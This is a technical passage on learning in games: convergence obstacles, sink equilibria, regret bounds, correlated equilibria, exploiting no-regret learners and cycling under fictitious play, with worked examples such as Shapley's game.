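Six cells are pure equilibria: top-left, top-right, centre-right, centre-middle, bottom-middle and bottom-left. Each shares one player's action with the next in this list, and the last shares one with the first. All mixtures between neighbours are also equilibria, so the equilibria form a closed loop with six sides, along which each player's payoff varies between −1 and 1.

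The argument can be explained without the algebraic topology of the original. Suppose a convergent rule exists. The loop lies in the space of mixed strategies, which has no holes, so we can stretch a sheet across the loop within that space. Let every point of the sheet move according to the rule. Eventually the whole sheet lies in a thin tube around the loop, because every path approaches the equilibria and the falling function makes them do so at a common pace. The edge of the sheet has not moved, since it consists of equilibria. But a sheet inside a thin tube cannot span the loop, just as a soap film cannot span a ring without crossing the hole. Therefore, no such rule exists.

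The proof needs the pace of convergence to be uniform. Gil Kalai and, independently, Venkat Anantharam suggested a system on a disc in which every point moves straight up at speed 1 − x² − y². Every point on the rim is at rest, and every path converges to the rim. Tiny jumps along the rim lead from the top of the disc back to the bottom, so the whole disc is chain recurrent and no suitable falling function exists. The example would count as convergent under a weaker definition.

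Another reply is that the game is degenerate, meaning that some mixed strategy has more best responses than actions it plays with positive probability. Almost all games are non-degenerate, and for these Milionis and colleagues themselves construct a convergent rule. It moves every state straight towards one chosen equilibrium, at a speed proportional to the total the players could gain by deviating. Players can only use this rule if they have already computed an equilibrium.

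The obstacle also remains for approximate equilibria, states where no player can gain more than ε by deviating. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the theorem extends to these states for ε up to about 0.09, and it then applies to a region of games around the original one. This version, however, requires the rule to remain at rest at every approximate equilibrium, which is a stronger assumption.

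The theorem does not apply to random rules. Players who keep switching to random mixed strategies until no one can gain much by deviating will eventually reach an approximate equilibrium, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the game.

### The cost of computing each step

Since one rule converges by heading straight for an equilibrium, the real obstacle to convergence seems to be computation. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, call a rule locally tractable if a computer can work out each step in time polynomial in the size of the game. They conjecture that if a locally tractable rule converges to Nash equilibria in every game, then P = PPAD. PPAD is the class of problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium, and few researchers expect all of them to have fast algorithms.

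They prove this for rules that move straight towards one equilibrium. A single step from any state gives a line that contains the equilibrium, and a fast algorithm can find all equilibria on a given line, so one step of the rule would be enough to solve the game. For a more elaborate family, which divides the strategy space into slabs with separate equilibria, local tractability would imply NP = RP, which is also unlikely. For any convergent rule that comes with an easily computed function that only increases or only decreases along the rule's paths, local tractability would imply PPAD = CLS.

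The general conjecture is harder because a rule whose steps are easy to compute might need exponentially many of them to reach an equilibrium, and so would not give a fast way to find one. Biggar and colleagues also show that no proof can rely only on querying the rule at a limited number of states. The rule could match an ordinary learning equation at those states and move play toward an equilibrium at all others, so the queries would provide no new information.

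The conjecture is about rules that must work in all games. Even if it is true, simple rules can converge in large classes of games, as they do in potential games.

### Sink equilibria

If learning cannot always reach Nash equilibria, one can instead define the solution of a game as the states that learning does reach. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* proposed using Conley's components as the solution. Milionis and colleagues later objected that these components can change abruptly when the equation changes slightly, which is a problem when the equation only roughly describes behaviour. Much recent work has looked for attractors instead, using a simple diagram of the game.

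The preference graph has a node for each combination of pure actions. When two combinations differ only in one player's action, an arrow points to the one that player prefers. A sink equilibrium is a set of nodes that no arrow leaves and in which every node can be reached from every other along the arrows. In the running game, all arrows lead towards mutual defection, which is the only sink equilibrium. In matching pennies, the arrows form a cycle through all four cells, so the four cells are one sink equilibrium. Unlike pure Nash equilibria, sink equilibria exist in every game, and a computer can find them quickly.

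Oliver Biggar and Iman Shames proved that every attractor of the replicator dynamics contains at least one sink equilibrium, so there are only finitely many attractors. They conjectured that attractors and sink equilibria correspond one to one. *Preference graphs*, a 2025 survey, reports that this correspondence holds in zero-sum games, where the single sink equilibrium determines the single attractor.

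Biggar and Papadimitriou then showed that the conjecture does not hold in general by building a two-player game with two sink equilibria but only one attractor. Their game relies on the fact that learners change their probabilities at the same time, whereas an arrow represents a switch by one player alone. Suppose each of two players would gain by switching alone from some combination in a sink equilibrium. If both begin to shift, they also give some probability to the combination in which both have switched, which may lie outside the sink. Play can then leave the sink through the interior of the strategy space, where the graph has no arrows.

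*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* describes cases in which the graph is enough to identify an attractor. If the sink equilibrium is a single cycle of combinations with no way out, the edges joining those combinations form an attractor. One example is a game by Lloyd Shapley with three actions per player, where the cycle has six combinations.

In other cases, the sizes of the payoffs matter. Abbadi and colleagues present four games that have the same preference graph and differ in a single payoff, yet play converges to different faces of the strategy space. They also give a payoff-based test that compares each action combination β inside a set with each combination α outside it. The test adds up the gains each player would get by switching alone from its action in β to its action in α. If the sum is negative for every such pair, the region spanned by the set is an attractor.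 In the running game, mutual defection passes this test because the sum is minus the number of players who cooperate in α.

An attractor alone does not determine what the players earn. In matching pennies, the attractor is the whole square of mixed strategies, where expected payoffs range from −1 to 1. In Shapley's game, the average payoff depends on how long play stays near each of the six action combinations.

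## Which average payoffs regret-minimising learners can reach

If players keep their regret small, one can bound their average payoffs without knowing the path of play. Regret depends only on how often the players choose each combination of actions, so a limit on regret also limits which of these joint frequencies, and therefore which average payoffs, can persist.

### External and swap regret

External regret is the average payoff the best single action would have earned against the opponents' actual choices, minus the average payoff the player received. In the ten-round example from the running prisoner's dilemma, the row player averaged 2.3. The column player cooperated in six rounds, so constant defection would have earned 6×4 + 4×1 = 28, an average of 2.8. The row player's external regret is therefore 0.5.

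Swap regret is the average gain per round from replacing each action, in all the rounds where the player chose it, with the action that would have done best in those rounds. It is never smaller than external regret, because replacing every action with the same one is a special case.

If a player has only two actions, a rule that makes external regret vanish also makes swap regret vanish. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, point out that the gain from swapping the two actions is the sum of the gains from always playing one and always playing the other. With three or more actions, the two kinds of regret can differ widely.

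A no-regret rule is one whose average external regret falls to zero or below as the number of rounds grows, whatever the opponents do. Such a rule has to randomise, because an opponent who can predict each choice can give the chosen action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. The player's average payoff is then 0, while some fixed action would have averaged at least 1/2.

### Multiplicative weights

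The standard example of a no-regret rule is multiplicative weights, called exponential learning in earlier sections. Hartline traces it to papers by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth (1994) and by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire (1997). With k actions and payoffs between 0 and h, the probability of playing each action is proportional to its weight (1 + ε)^(U/h), where U is the total payoff the action would have earned so far and ε is the step size.

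The regret bound comes from estimating the sum of the weights in two ways. The sum starts at k. In a round where the player's expected payoff is v, it grows by a factor of at most 1 + εv/h, which is at most e^(εv/h). If A is the player's expected total after n rounds and B is the total of the best single action, then

(1 + ε)^(B/h) ≤ sum of weights ≤ k × e^(εA/h).

Taking logarithms and using ln(1 + ε) ≥ ε − ε² gives

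A ≥ (1 − ε)B − (h/ε) ln k.

Since B is at most hn, the average regret is at most εh + h ln k/(εn). Setting ε = √(ln k/n) makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of 2h√(ln k/n).

The bound requires a step size that suits the number of rounds. With a fixed ε, the guarantee never gets better than εh, and with large steps the guarantee is useless. The drivers who all switched roads each day had an average travel time of 0.96, although either road would have averaged 0.5, so their regret stayed at 0.46 forever.

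A player who sees only its own payoffs can run the same rule on the payoff estimates described earlier, if it also sometimes picks actions at random. This version is called Exp3, and Hartline reports a bound of 2.63h√(k ln k/n) for it, due to Peter Auer and colleagues.

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn any rule with low external regret into one with low swap regret. The player runs k copies of the rule, one for each action, and each copy recommends a mixed strategy. The player then plays a mixed strategy p chosen so that drawing a copy according to p, and then an action according to that copy's recommendation, gives each action the same probability as p does. Each copy receives the round's payoffs multiplied by the probability that p gives to its own action. If every copy has external regret of at most r, the player's swap regret is at most kr.

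### From regret to sets of equilibria

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint frequency of play under which no player would have gained by playing one fixed action throughout. A correlated equilibrium also requires that no player would have gained by replacing some or all of its actions, where the substitute can depend on the action replaced. A common interpretation of both uses a mediator who draws a combination of actions and tells each player only its own part. In a correlated equilibrium, every player is willing to follow the recommendation after hearing it. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that each player does at least as well by promising in advance to follow it as by committing to a fixed action.

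When all players use no-regret rules, the joint frequency of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. The proof is short. Let f(a) be the share of rounds with the action combination a. Had a player always chosen action b, its average payoff would have changed by the sum, over all a, of

f(a) × [payoff when the player switches from a to b − payoff at a].

Vanishing regret means that the upper limit of this sum is at most zero for every player and every b. If the frequencies kept returning to points at least some fixed distance from the set, a subsequence of those points would converge to a limit outside the set, because frequencies lie in a bounded region. But the sum is continuous in f, so the limit would satisfy every inequality that defines the set, which is a contradiction. The same argument, with sums for replacements instead of fixed actions, shows that the frequencies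 approach the set of correlated equilibria when swap regret vanishes.

Both sets are polytopes because finitely many linear inequalities define them. Average payoffs are linear in f, so in a two-player game the pairs of average payoffs approach a convex polygon, which may be a single point.

In the long run, a no-regret learner's average payoff is at least its maximin payoff, whatever the other players do. The maximin payoff is the highest expected payoff that a player can guarantee with a mixed strategy. Against the opponents' actual choices, the maximin strategy would have averaged at least this much. The best single action would have done at least as well as that strategy, since a mixture's payoff is an average over single actions. A no-regret learner does at least as well as the best single action in the long run.

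In a two-player zero-sum game, this guarantee is tight because of the minimax theorem, which Roughgarden (2017) proves in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*. The most that one player can secure equals the least to which the other can hold it, and this amount is the value of the game. If both players' average regret is at most r, each player's average payoff is within r of the game's value to that player, even while their strategies cycle as described earlier. Each player's action frequencies also approach a maximin strategy, but the players' actions may stay correlated. For example, in rock-paper-scissors, playing the six outcomes without a tie equally often is a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

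### The running prisoner's dilemma

A player who cooperates in a share x of rounds, against an opponent who cooperates in a share y, earns an average payoff of 1 + 3y − x. Constant defection would have earned 1 + 3y, so the player's external regret is exactly x. If regret tends to zero, the share of cooperation does too, and two no-regret learners both average 1 in the long run. Constant mutual defection is the only coarse correlated equilibrium.

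Over 10,000 rounds, the bound for multiplicative weights allows each player to cooperate in up to 6.7% of rounds. Each player actually cooperates in about 3.3% of them, or 335 rounds, and receives an average payoff of about 1.07.

A player with low regret may still have earned less than it could have. Two grim-trigger players who always cooperate each average 3, although their regret is 1 per round, the highest possible in this game. A no-regret learner facing tit-for-tat stops cooperating, so tit-for-tat stops as well, and the learner averages 1, whereas constant cooperation would have earned it 3. Regret leaves out this loss because it takes the opponent's actual choices as fixed, even though different play could have changed them.

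### A game with a wide range of payoffs

Hartline uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the payoff is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and −6 for each player in a tie. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3, so they tie in a third of the rounds and average −2 each.

If the players instead spread their play evenly over the six cells without a tie, they average 0. This is a correlated equilibrium. A player who chose rock knows that the opponent chose paper or scissors with equal probability, so rock earns 0 on average, while switching to paper would earn −3.5 and switching to scissors −2.5. Players reach these frequencies if they take turns playing a best response to each other. Play cycles through the six cells forever, and the average payoff is 2 higher than in the Nash equilibrium.

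Coarse correlated equilibria can heavily favour one player. Suppose a tie in rock-paper-scissors gives the column player −6, and the row player wins every round, with the three winning cells equally frequent. The column player averages −1 but has no external regret, because any fixed action would have tied in a third of the rounds and averaged −2. It does have swap regret. Whenever it chose rock, the opponent chose paper, so scissors would have earned 2 more.

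In a correlated equilibrium, the row player can win at most 7/9 of the rounds. When the column player chooses scissors, the row player chooses rock with probability 7/9 and paper with probability 2/9. Keeping scissors and switching to paper both earn −5/9, so the column player gains nothing by switching to paper.

| | Lowest average for one player | Highest average for one player | Highest equal average for both |
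|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Correlated equilibria | −2 | 5/9 | 0 |
| Coarse correlated equilibria | −2 | 1 | 0 |

Each player's maximin payoff is also −2. The coarse correlated equilibria of this game yield every feasible pair of payoffs that gives both players at least −2, the widest range the folk theorem allows. An observer who knows only that both players have no external regret can therefore infer nothing about their payoffs in this game beyond the maximin guarantee.

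### Approaching a set without settling down

Joint frequencies can approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria without converging to any point in it. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, prove that for any two coarse correlated equilibria of a game, some no-regret rules produce joint frequencies that keep moving back and forth between them, coming arbitrarily close to each.

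Their construction resembles the earlier example in which blocks of growing length produced an average without a limit. The players follow a fixed schedule that reproduces one equilibrium, then a schedule that reproduces the other, and switch between the two less and less often. If a player departs from the schedule, the others change to an ordinary no-regret rule, which protects them against any opponent. In the modified rock-paper-scissors, the row player could win every round under one schedule and the column player every round under the other. Each player's average payoff would then swing between nearly 1 and nearly −1 for ever, and neither player would have external regret.

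Such rules are contrived, but they show that vanishing regret alone does not determine the payoffs. The frequencies are certain to converge only if the game has a single coarse correlated equilibrium. In other games, the outcome depends on the learning rule. For example, in *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2022) study a rule that uses the last round's payoffs as a forecast of the next round's. With small enough steps, two such learners either come close to a Nash equilibrium at some point or soon reach a coarse correlated equilibrium in which every fixed action would have been strictly worse. Anagnostides and colleagues argue that cycling can be useful, since uncoupled players cannot correlate their actions without it.

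The players' current probabilities may not converge either, even if the game has only one coarse correlated equilibrium. Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning*, consider games such as matching pennies, where two players have two actions each and every equilibrium is fully mixed. They assume that:

- each player's total regret grows no faster than √t, the best possible rate;
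- its probabilities depend only on the round number and the share of rounds in which the opponent has chosen each action;
- the probability of an action only rises, or only falls, as that share increases.

Under these conditions, the mixed strategies cannot converge to the equilibrium with probability 1.

Randomness in the opponent's choices is enough to keep a learner's probabilities moving. If the opponent tosses a fair coin in every round of matching pennies, the number of heads after t rounds differs from t/2 by an amount of order √t. Multiplicative weights with steps of order 1/√t turns that difference into a change in the learner's odds that does not shrink with time. Rules that forecast the next payoff can converge if the players see each other's exact probabilities, but Muthukumar and colleagues show that these rules also keep moving if the players see only the actions. Average payoffs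 still converge to their equilibrium values.

### Playing against someone who plans

A planner who knows the learner's payoffs and rule can choose actions to influence what the learner does later. The natural benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the highest expected payoff the planner could get by announcing a mixed strategy to which the learner best responds, with ties broken in the planner's favour.

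Deng and colleagues prove that a planner can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner if none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. The planner plays the Stackelberg strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the desired response is strictly best for the learner. The learner can then choose other actions in only a vanishing share of rounds.

The planner cannot get more than the Stackelberg value if the game is constant-sum, if the learner has only two actions, or if the learner has no swap regret. The swap-regret case best explains the others. If we group the rounds by the learner's action and swap regret vanishes, each action that the learner uses regularly is nearly a best response to the planner's frequencies within its group. The planner could have announced those frequencies as a strategy, so it earns at most about the Stackelberg value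 in that group. In the running prisoner's dilemma, the learner has two actions and defects whatever the planner announces, so the Stackelberg value is 1 and no plan can earn more.

A learner that has three actions and minimises only external regret can be exploited. Deng and colleagues use the following game, where the planner chooses the row, its payoff comes first, and δ is a small positive number.

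| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, δ | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. If the planner announces that it will play Bottom with probability above 1/2, the learner plays Middle and the planner gets −2. At any lower probability, the planner gets at most 0 whether the learner plays Left or Right.

Suppose instead that the planner plays Top for T/2 rounds and then Bottom for T/2 rounds, against a learner who mostly plays the action with the highest total payoff so far, as multiplicative weights does. After the first half, the totals are δT/2 for Left, −T/2 for Middle and 0 for Right, so the learner has mostly played Left, which earns the planner 0. After the switch to Bottom, Left's total soon falls below Right's, while Middle's rises by 1 per round and needs the whole second half to get back to 0. The learner therefore plays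 Right for most of the second half, and the planner gets 2 per round, for an overall average close to 1. The learner averages about 0 and has almost no external regret, but playing Middle whenever it played Right would have earned it 1 more per round in nearly half the rounds.

This gain depends on play stopping at round T. By then Left's total is about T/2 below Right's, and each round of Top closes the gap by only δ. Preparing a second run would therefore take about T/(2δ) rounds, with a payoff of −2 in each. If the planner returns to its Stackelberg strategy, its average payoff drifts back to 0. In other games, a planner may also be able to raise its long-run average, by steering the learner's totals through a cycle that it can repeat forever.

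Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that unless P = NP, no fast algorithm for planning against a learner can always come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan's payoff over a given number of rounds. Their result covers multiplicative weights and every other rule that gives little probability to actions whose total payoffs are far behind, with suitable step sizes. They leave open whether the same holds for the long-run average, where a temporary gain may disappear.

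Planning is even harder when the planner doesn't know the learner's payoffs. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* reports an earlier result that a planner may need exponentially many rounds to approach the Stackelberg value against learners who respond to running totals and forget slowly.

In zero-sum games, planning against a regret-minimising learner is easy but gains little. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that an opponent who best-responds to the learner's current probabilities in each round earns a total that falls short of the best plan's by at most the learner's regret. The opponent's total gain above the value of the game is also at most that regret, so the average gain per round tends to zero. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) constructs opponents who force total regret of the same order as the upper bound, which is √T for well-chosen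 step sizes. In a further paper, *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026), Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis give the example of a penalty taker who knows how the goalkeeper learns. They find that noise in the learner's information need not prevent total gains of order √T. Over a million rounds, such a gain is of the order of 0.001 per round.

### Misreporting payoffs to one's own learner

People who delegate play to a learning program usually have to tell it their payoffs. Kolumbus and Nisan ask whether they should tell it the truth. One of their examples is a variant of matching pennies:

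| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Bottom | −1, 3 | 1, −1 |

Two no-regret programs given the true payoffs reach the frequencies of the game's only equilibrium, in which the row player chooses Top with probability 2/3 and the column player chooses Left with probability 2/5. The row player's average payoff is 1/5. If the row player's user enters 1 instead of 2 for the top-left cell, the programs reach the equilibrium of the declared game instead. The row program still plays Top with probability 2/3, but the column program now plays Left half the time, which raises the row player's true average payoff to 1/3.

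This works because a mixed equilibrium keeps the opponent indifferent. The column program's frequencies settle where the row program's two actions seem equally good under the numbers the row player's user entered, so those numbers determine what the column program does. If both users misreport until neither can gain by changing their entry, they end up with 1/5 and 1/3, the same as if both had reported truthfully.

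In other games, misreporting can leave every player worse off. Kolumbus and Nisan consider two firms that choose how much to produce, with a price that falls as total output rises. Each firm has a unit cost of 1/2 and earns 1/36 if both report it truthfully. If only one firm misreports, and reports a cost of 3/8, it earns 1/32 because its program produces more and the rival's program responds by producing less. If both firms misreport optimally, each reports 2/5 and earns 1/50.

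A player with a dominant action can also gain from misreporting whenever its Stackelberg value exceeds its equilibrium payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma used as the running example, these values are equal, so neither user can gain by misreporting unilaterally.

Users can gain in that game if their programs may pay each other. Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, study users who commit their programs to payments that depend on the actions played. Suppose the row player's program pays the column player's program slightly more than 1 whenever the column program cooperates. Cooperation is then the column program's dominant action, while the row program still defects. The row player averages just under 3 and the column player just over 1, both more than under mutual defection. If both users make this offer, both programs learn to cooperate, the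 payments cancel out, and each user averages 3.

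## Average payoffs when play cycles for ever

Players with low regret may never settle. In two-player games, cycling often does not lower their average payoffs, even though each player is always acting on experience that is about to go out of date. Some cycles give exactly the equilibrium payoff on average, and others give more.

### Replicator paths that stay away from the edge

Under the replicator dynamics, the logarithm of xᵢ, the probability of action i, changes at the rate uᵢ − ū, the action's expected payoff minus the player's own. Integrating from time 0 to T and dividing by T gives

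(ln xᵢ(T) − ln xᵢ(0))/T = (time average of uᵢ) − (time average of ū).

If the probability of action i never falls below 0.01, the left side is at most 4.6/T in size, so it goes to 0 as T grows. In the long run, the player therefore earns the same on average as action i would have earned. If the probabilities of all the player's actions stay above some fixed positive number, this is true of every action.

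In a two-player game, uᵢ is linear in the opponent's probabilities, so its time average is the payoff of action i against the opponent's time-averaged strategy. In the limit, all the player's actions do equally well against that strategy. When both players' paths stay away from the edge, the two time-averaged strategies approach the set of Nash equilibria. If there is only one equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, each player's average payoff converges to its payoff there.

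On the matching pennies path that starts with heads probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the first player's expected payoff swings between −0.2 and 0.2 and averages 0. The argument does not require a zero-sum game. In the variant of matching pennies that Kolumbus and Nisan gave to two learning programs, the equilibrium payoffs are 1/5 for the row player and 1/3 for the column player, and two replicator learners who circle the equilibrium average exactly these payoffs. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm extend the result to follow-the-regularized-leader, where a path may touch the edge of the strategy space and leave it again. They require only that the differences between the running payoff totals of each player's actions stay bounded.

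### Gradient ascent with two actions

A gradient-ascent learner changes its action probabilities in the direction that raises its expected payoff fastest. With two actions, the probability of the first changes at a rate equal to the first action's expected payoff minus the second's, and stays between 0 and 1. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2000) proved in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* that when two players with two actions each learn this way in very small steps, either their strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium or their average payoffs converge to those of a Nash equilibrium.

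The cycling case is easy to check in the same variant of matching pennies. Let a be the distance of the row player's probability of Top from its equilibrium value of 2/3, and b the distance of the column player's probability of Left from 2/5. The learning equations are da/dt = 5b and db/dt = −6a, so play follows an ellipse on which 6a² + 5b² is constant. The row player's expected payoff is

1/5 + 5ab + (4/3)b.

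Over a full lap, a, b and ab all average 0, so the average payoff is 1/5. If the ellipse through the starting point does not fit inside the square of probabilities, play hits an edge and moves along it until it reaches the largest ellipse that fits.

In all other cases the strategies converge. The running example, the prisoner's dilemma, is one of these, because the payoff from cooperating is always 1 lower than the payoff from defecting. Each player's probability of cooperating falls at a constant rate and reaches 0 within one unit of time, so both players' long-run average payoff is 1. In games where both players want to match, play converges to a corner, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will be the better one.

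Singh and colleagues assume that each player sees the other's probabilities. They also sketch a proof for finite steps that shrink, for instance in proportion to k^(−2/3) in round k. With these steps, a lap that begins in round k takes a number of rounds proportional to k^(2/3). This is a shrinking share of all rounds played, so the average payoffs converge. With steps of 1/k, each lap of the ellipse above would multiply the total number of rounds played by about 3.1, and the average payoffs would oscillate for ever.

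### Replicator paths that approach the edge

The replicator formula still bounds average payoffs when probabilities come close to 0. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the left side is at most ln(1/xᵢ(0))/T, and no action's average payoff can exceed the player's by more than that. At every time, at least one of the player's k actions has a probability of 1/k or more, and for that action the left side is at least −(ln k)/T. The player's average payoff therefore approaches the payoff of a best response to the opponent's time-averaged strategy, whatever path play takes.

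Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2009), in *Time Average Replicator and Best-Reply Dynamics*, explain why a player following the replicator dynamics ends up playing almost a best response to the opponent's average past play. Starting from equal probabilities, the player chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total payoff, which at time t is t times its average payoff. If an action's average payoff is 0.1 below the best one's, the player chooses it with a probability below 0.00005 at t = 100.

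The time averages therefore follow the best-response dynamics with a vanishing error. In these dynamics, the state always moves straight towards a best response to itself. By the limit-set theorem, the limit set of the time averages must be internally chain transitive for these dynamics. If the time averages converge, the limit is a Nash equilibrium. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995), in *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*, had already compared the replicator and best-response dynamics and found the same long-run behaviour in several games.

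With three or more players, the time average of a cycling orbit need not be an equilibrium, because an action's payoff depends on products of the other players' probabilities, and the average of a product need not equal the product of the averages. Hofbauer and colleagues cite a three-player game by Manfred Plank in which the time average of a closed orbit is not an equilibrium.

Average payoffs can also be far from equilibrium payoffs. Suppose three players sit in a ring, each shows heads or tails, and each receives 1 if its choice differs from that of the player before it. In the only equilibrium, all three toss fair coins and their total payoff averages 1.5. Under the replicator dynamics, almost every path approaches a cycle through the six outcomes in which the players do not all show the same face. In each of these outcomes, exactly two players differ from the player before them, so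 the total payoff approaches 2. This game is a version of one that Jordan published in 1993. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* reports that Robert Kleinberg and colleagues varied its payoffs and found that payoffs on the cycle can be arbitrarily higher than at the equilibrium.

### The payoff identity for fictitious play

Fictitious play makes explicit what replicator learners come to do approximately. Write p(t) and q(t) for the frequencies with which the row and column players have chosen their actions up to time t. In continuous time,

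dp/dt ∈ (BR(q) − p)/t and dq/dt ∈ (BR(p) − q)/t,

where BR is the set of best responses. The sign ∈ means that the motion is one of a set, as in the equations with several possible motions described earlier. Such an equation is called a differential inclusion.

The average payoff follows from a short argument, which Ostrovski and van Strien give in the language of calculus. Keep a running total of what each of the row player's actions would have earned so far. The best response to q is the action with the largest total, so the row player is always playing the current leader. The largest total then grows at exactly the rate at which the player is being rewarded. When a new leader takes over, the two totals are equal, so the largest total does not jump. The player's total payoff and the largest total therefore differ by a constant that depends only on the beginning of play. Dividing by T, we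 get

average payoff up to T − best-response payoff against q(T) → 0.

In the terms of the previous section, external regret vanishes, and the joint frequency of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

The identity needs a correction in discrete rounds. A player who chooses the leader at the start of a round may find another action ahead at the end of it, and each such change of leader lowers the total payoff by at most the difference between the highest and lowest payoff. The average payoff therefore falls short of the best-response payoff by at most that difference times the share of rounds in which the player switches. The correction vanishes if switches become rare. The fictitious-play pair who always chose the same action as each other switched in every round, and they earned 0 when a best response to the frequencies would have earned 1/2.

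In many games this is enough to find the payoffs. Fictitious-play learners in the running prisoner's dilemma example defect from their first best response onwards, so their long-run average payoff is 1. In zero-sum games, the frequencies approach the set of Nash equilibria. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) studies zero-sum games with a region of equilibria and gives conditions under which the frequencies never converge to any one of them. The average payoffs still converge, because each player's payoff is the same at every equilibrium of a zero-sum game.

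### Shapley's game

In Lloyd Shapley's game, each player has three actions. The row player wants to match the column player, and the column player wants to be one step ahead of the row player.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose each action with probability 1/3, which pays 1/3 each. Suppose instead that both use fictitious play in discrete rounds, start with their first action, and keep their current action when there is a tie. The column player soon moves to column 2, the row player follows to row 2, the column player moves on to column 3, and so on through six cells. The seventh to twelfth phases go like this:

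| Row, column | Rounds in phase | Last round | Row player's average | Column player's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 29 | 74 | 0.622 | 0.378 |
| 1, 2 | 44 | 118 | 0.390 | 0.610 |
| 2, 2 | 66 | 184 | 0.609 | 0.391 |
| 2, 3 | 98 | 282 | 0.397 | 0.603 |
| 3, 3 | 145 | 427 | 0.602 | 0.398 |
| 3, 1 | 214 | 641 | 0.401 | 0.599 |

The phases get longer because there is more past play to outweigh each time. When the row player switches from row 1 to row 2, the column player has chosen columns 1 and 2 equally often. Column 3 is behind by the length of the phase (1, 1), since columns 1 and 3 were level when that phase began. The phase (2, 2) adds its own length to column 2's lead over column 3, and the phase (2, 3) lasts until column 3 catches up. Apart from a few rounds lost to ties, each phase is therefore as long as the one before it plus the one three before it.

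Under this rule, phase lengths eventually grow by a constant factor θ ≈ 1.466 from one phase to the next, where θ³ = θ² + 1. Each cycle of six phases takes nearly ten times as many rounds as the previous one, so after a million rounds play has only reached the 32nd phase.

The row player receives 1 in every other phase and the column player receives 1 in the rest. A player's average payoff is close to θ/(1 + θ) ≈ 0.594 at the end of a phase in which it received 1, and close to 1/(1 + θ) ≈ 0.406 at the end of a phase in which it did not. Each player's average never converges but keeps swinging between these values, always above the equilibrium payoff of 1/3. The two averages always add up to 1, compared with 2/3 in equilibrium. In a 10,000-round simulation of Shapley's game, *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) found that the sum of the two best-response payoffs settled within 2,000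 rounds, while the players' possible gains from deviating kept fluctuating. The payoff identity explains the steady sum. Nearly all replicator learners in this game approach the same swings.

Both players still have swap regret, meaning that each could have earned more by replacing one action with another in every round they played it. Fictitious play does not remove this regret. For example, while the row player stays on row 1, the column player spends about 1.47 times as long on column 2 as on column 1, so the row player would have earned more by playing row 2 in all those rounds.

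*Preference graphs* (2025) points out that Shapley's argument covers every game with the same ordering of payoffs, whatever their exact values. But the starting point can matter. Ganzfried (2022) found in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* that, in one game of this class, randomly chosen first strategies led to the equilibrium frequencies about a third of the time.

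Reaching those frequencies does not guarantee the players a good payoff. Suppose play in the game above begins with row 1 and column 3. If ties are broken suitably, (3, 2) and then (2, 1) are best responses to past play, and after these three rounds each player has used every action once. Players who keep repeating these three cells match the equilibrium frequencies but earn 0 in every round.

### Learners who forget

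The averages in Shapley's game have no limit because each player weights all past rounds equally. In *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria*, Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2009) have players give each round δ times the weight of the round after it, with δ below 1. Beliefs still cycle, but at a constant speed, so time averages converge. When δ is close to 1, average play is close to the time average of the best-response cycle, which they call the TASP (time average of the Shapley polygon).

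In Shapley's game, this makes all six phases equally long. With δ = 0.99, each lasts roughly 38 rounds. The players receive 1 in alternate phases, so each averages 1/2, compared with 1/3 at the equilibrium.

Benaïm and colleagues work mainly with versions of rock-paper-scissors in which members of one large population meet at random. In one of their games, a tie pays 0, a win pays 1, and a loss costs 3 for rock and scissors and 2 for paper. The equilibrium probabilities of rock, paper and scissors are about 0.28, 0.31 and 0.41. The learners' long-run average shares are about 0.29, 0.34 and 0.37, so an experimenter who looked only at averages could easily conclude that play had reached equilibrium. Benaïm and colleagues suggest that this happened in laboratory markets, where average prices matched the equilibrium distribution although prices were cycling.

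At the equilibrium, each player averages −17/32, or about −0.53. Learners who share the same beliefs do better, averaging about 0, because they all choose the same action at the same time and so nearly always tie. The payoff identity gives the same average, since the best-response payoff is exactly 0 throughout the cycle.

### Games where cycling wins or loses

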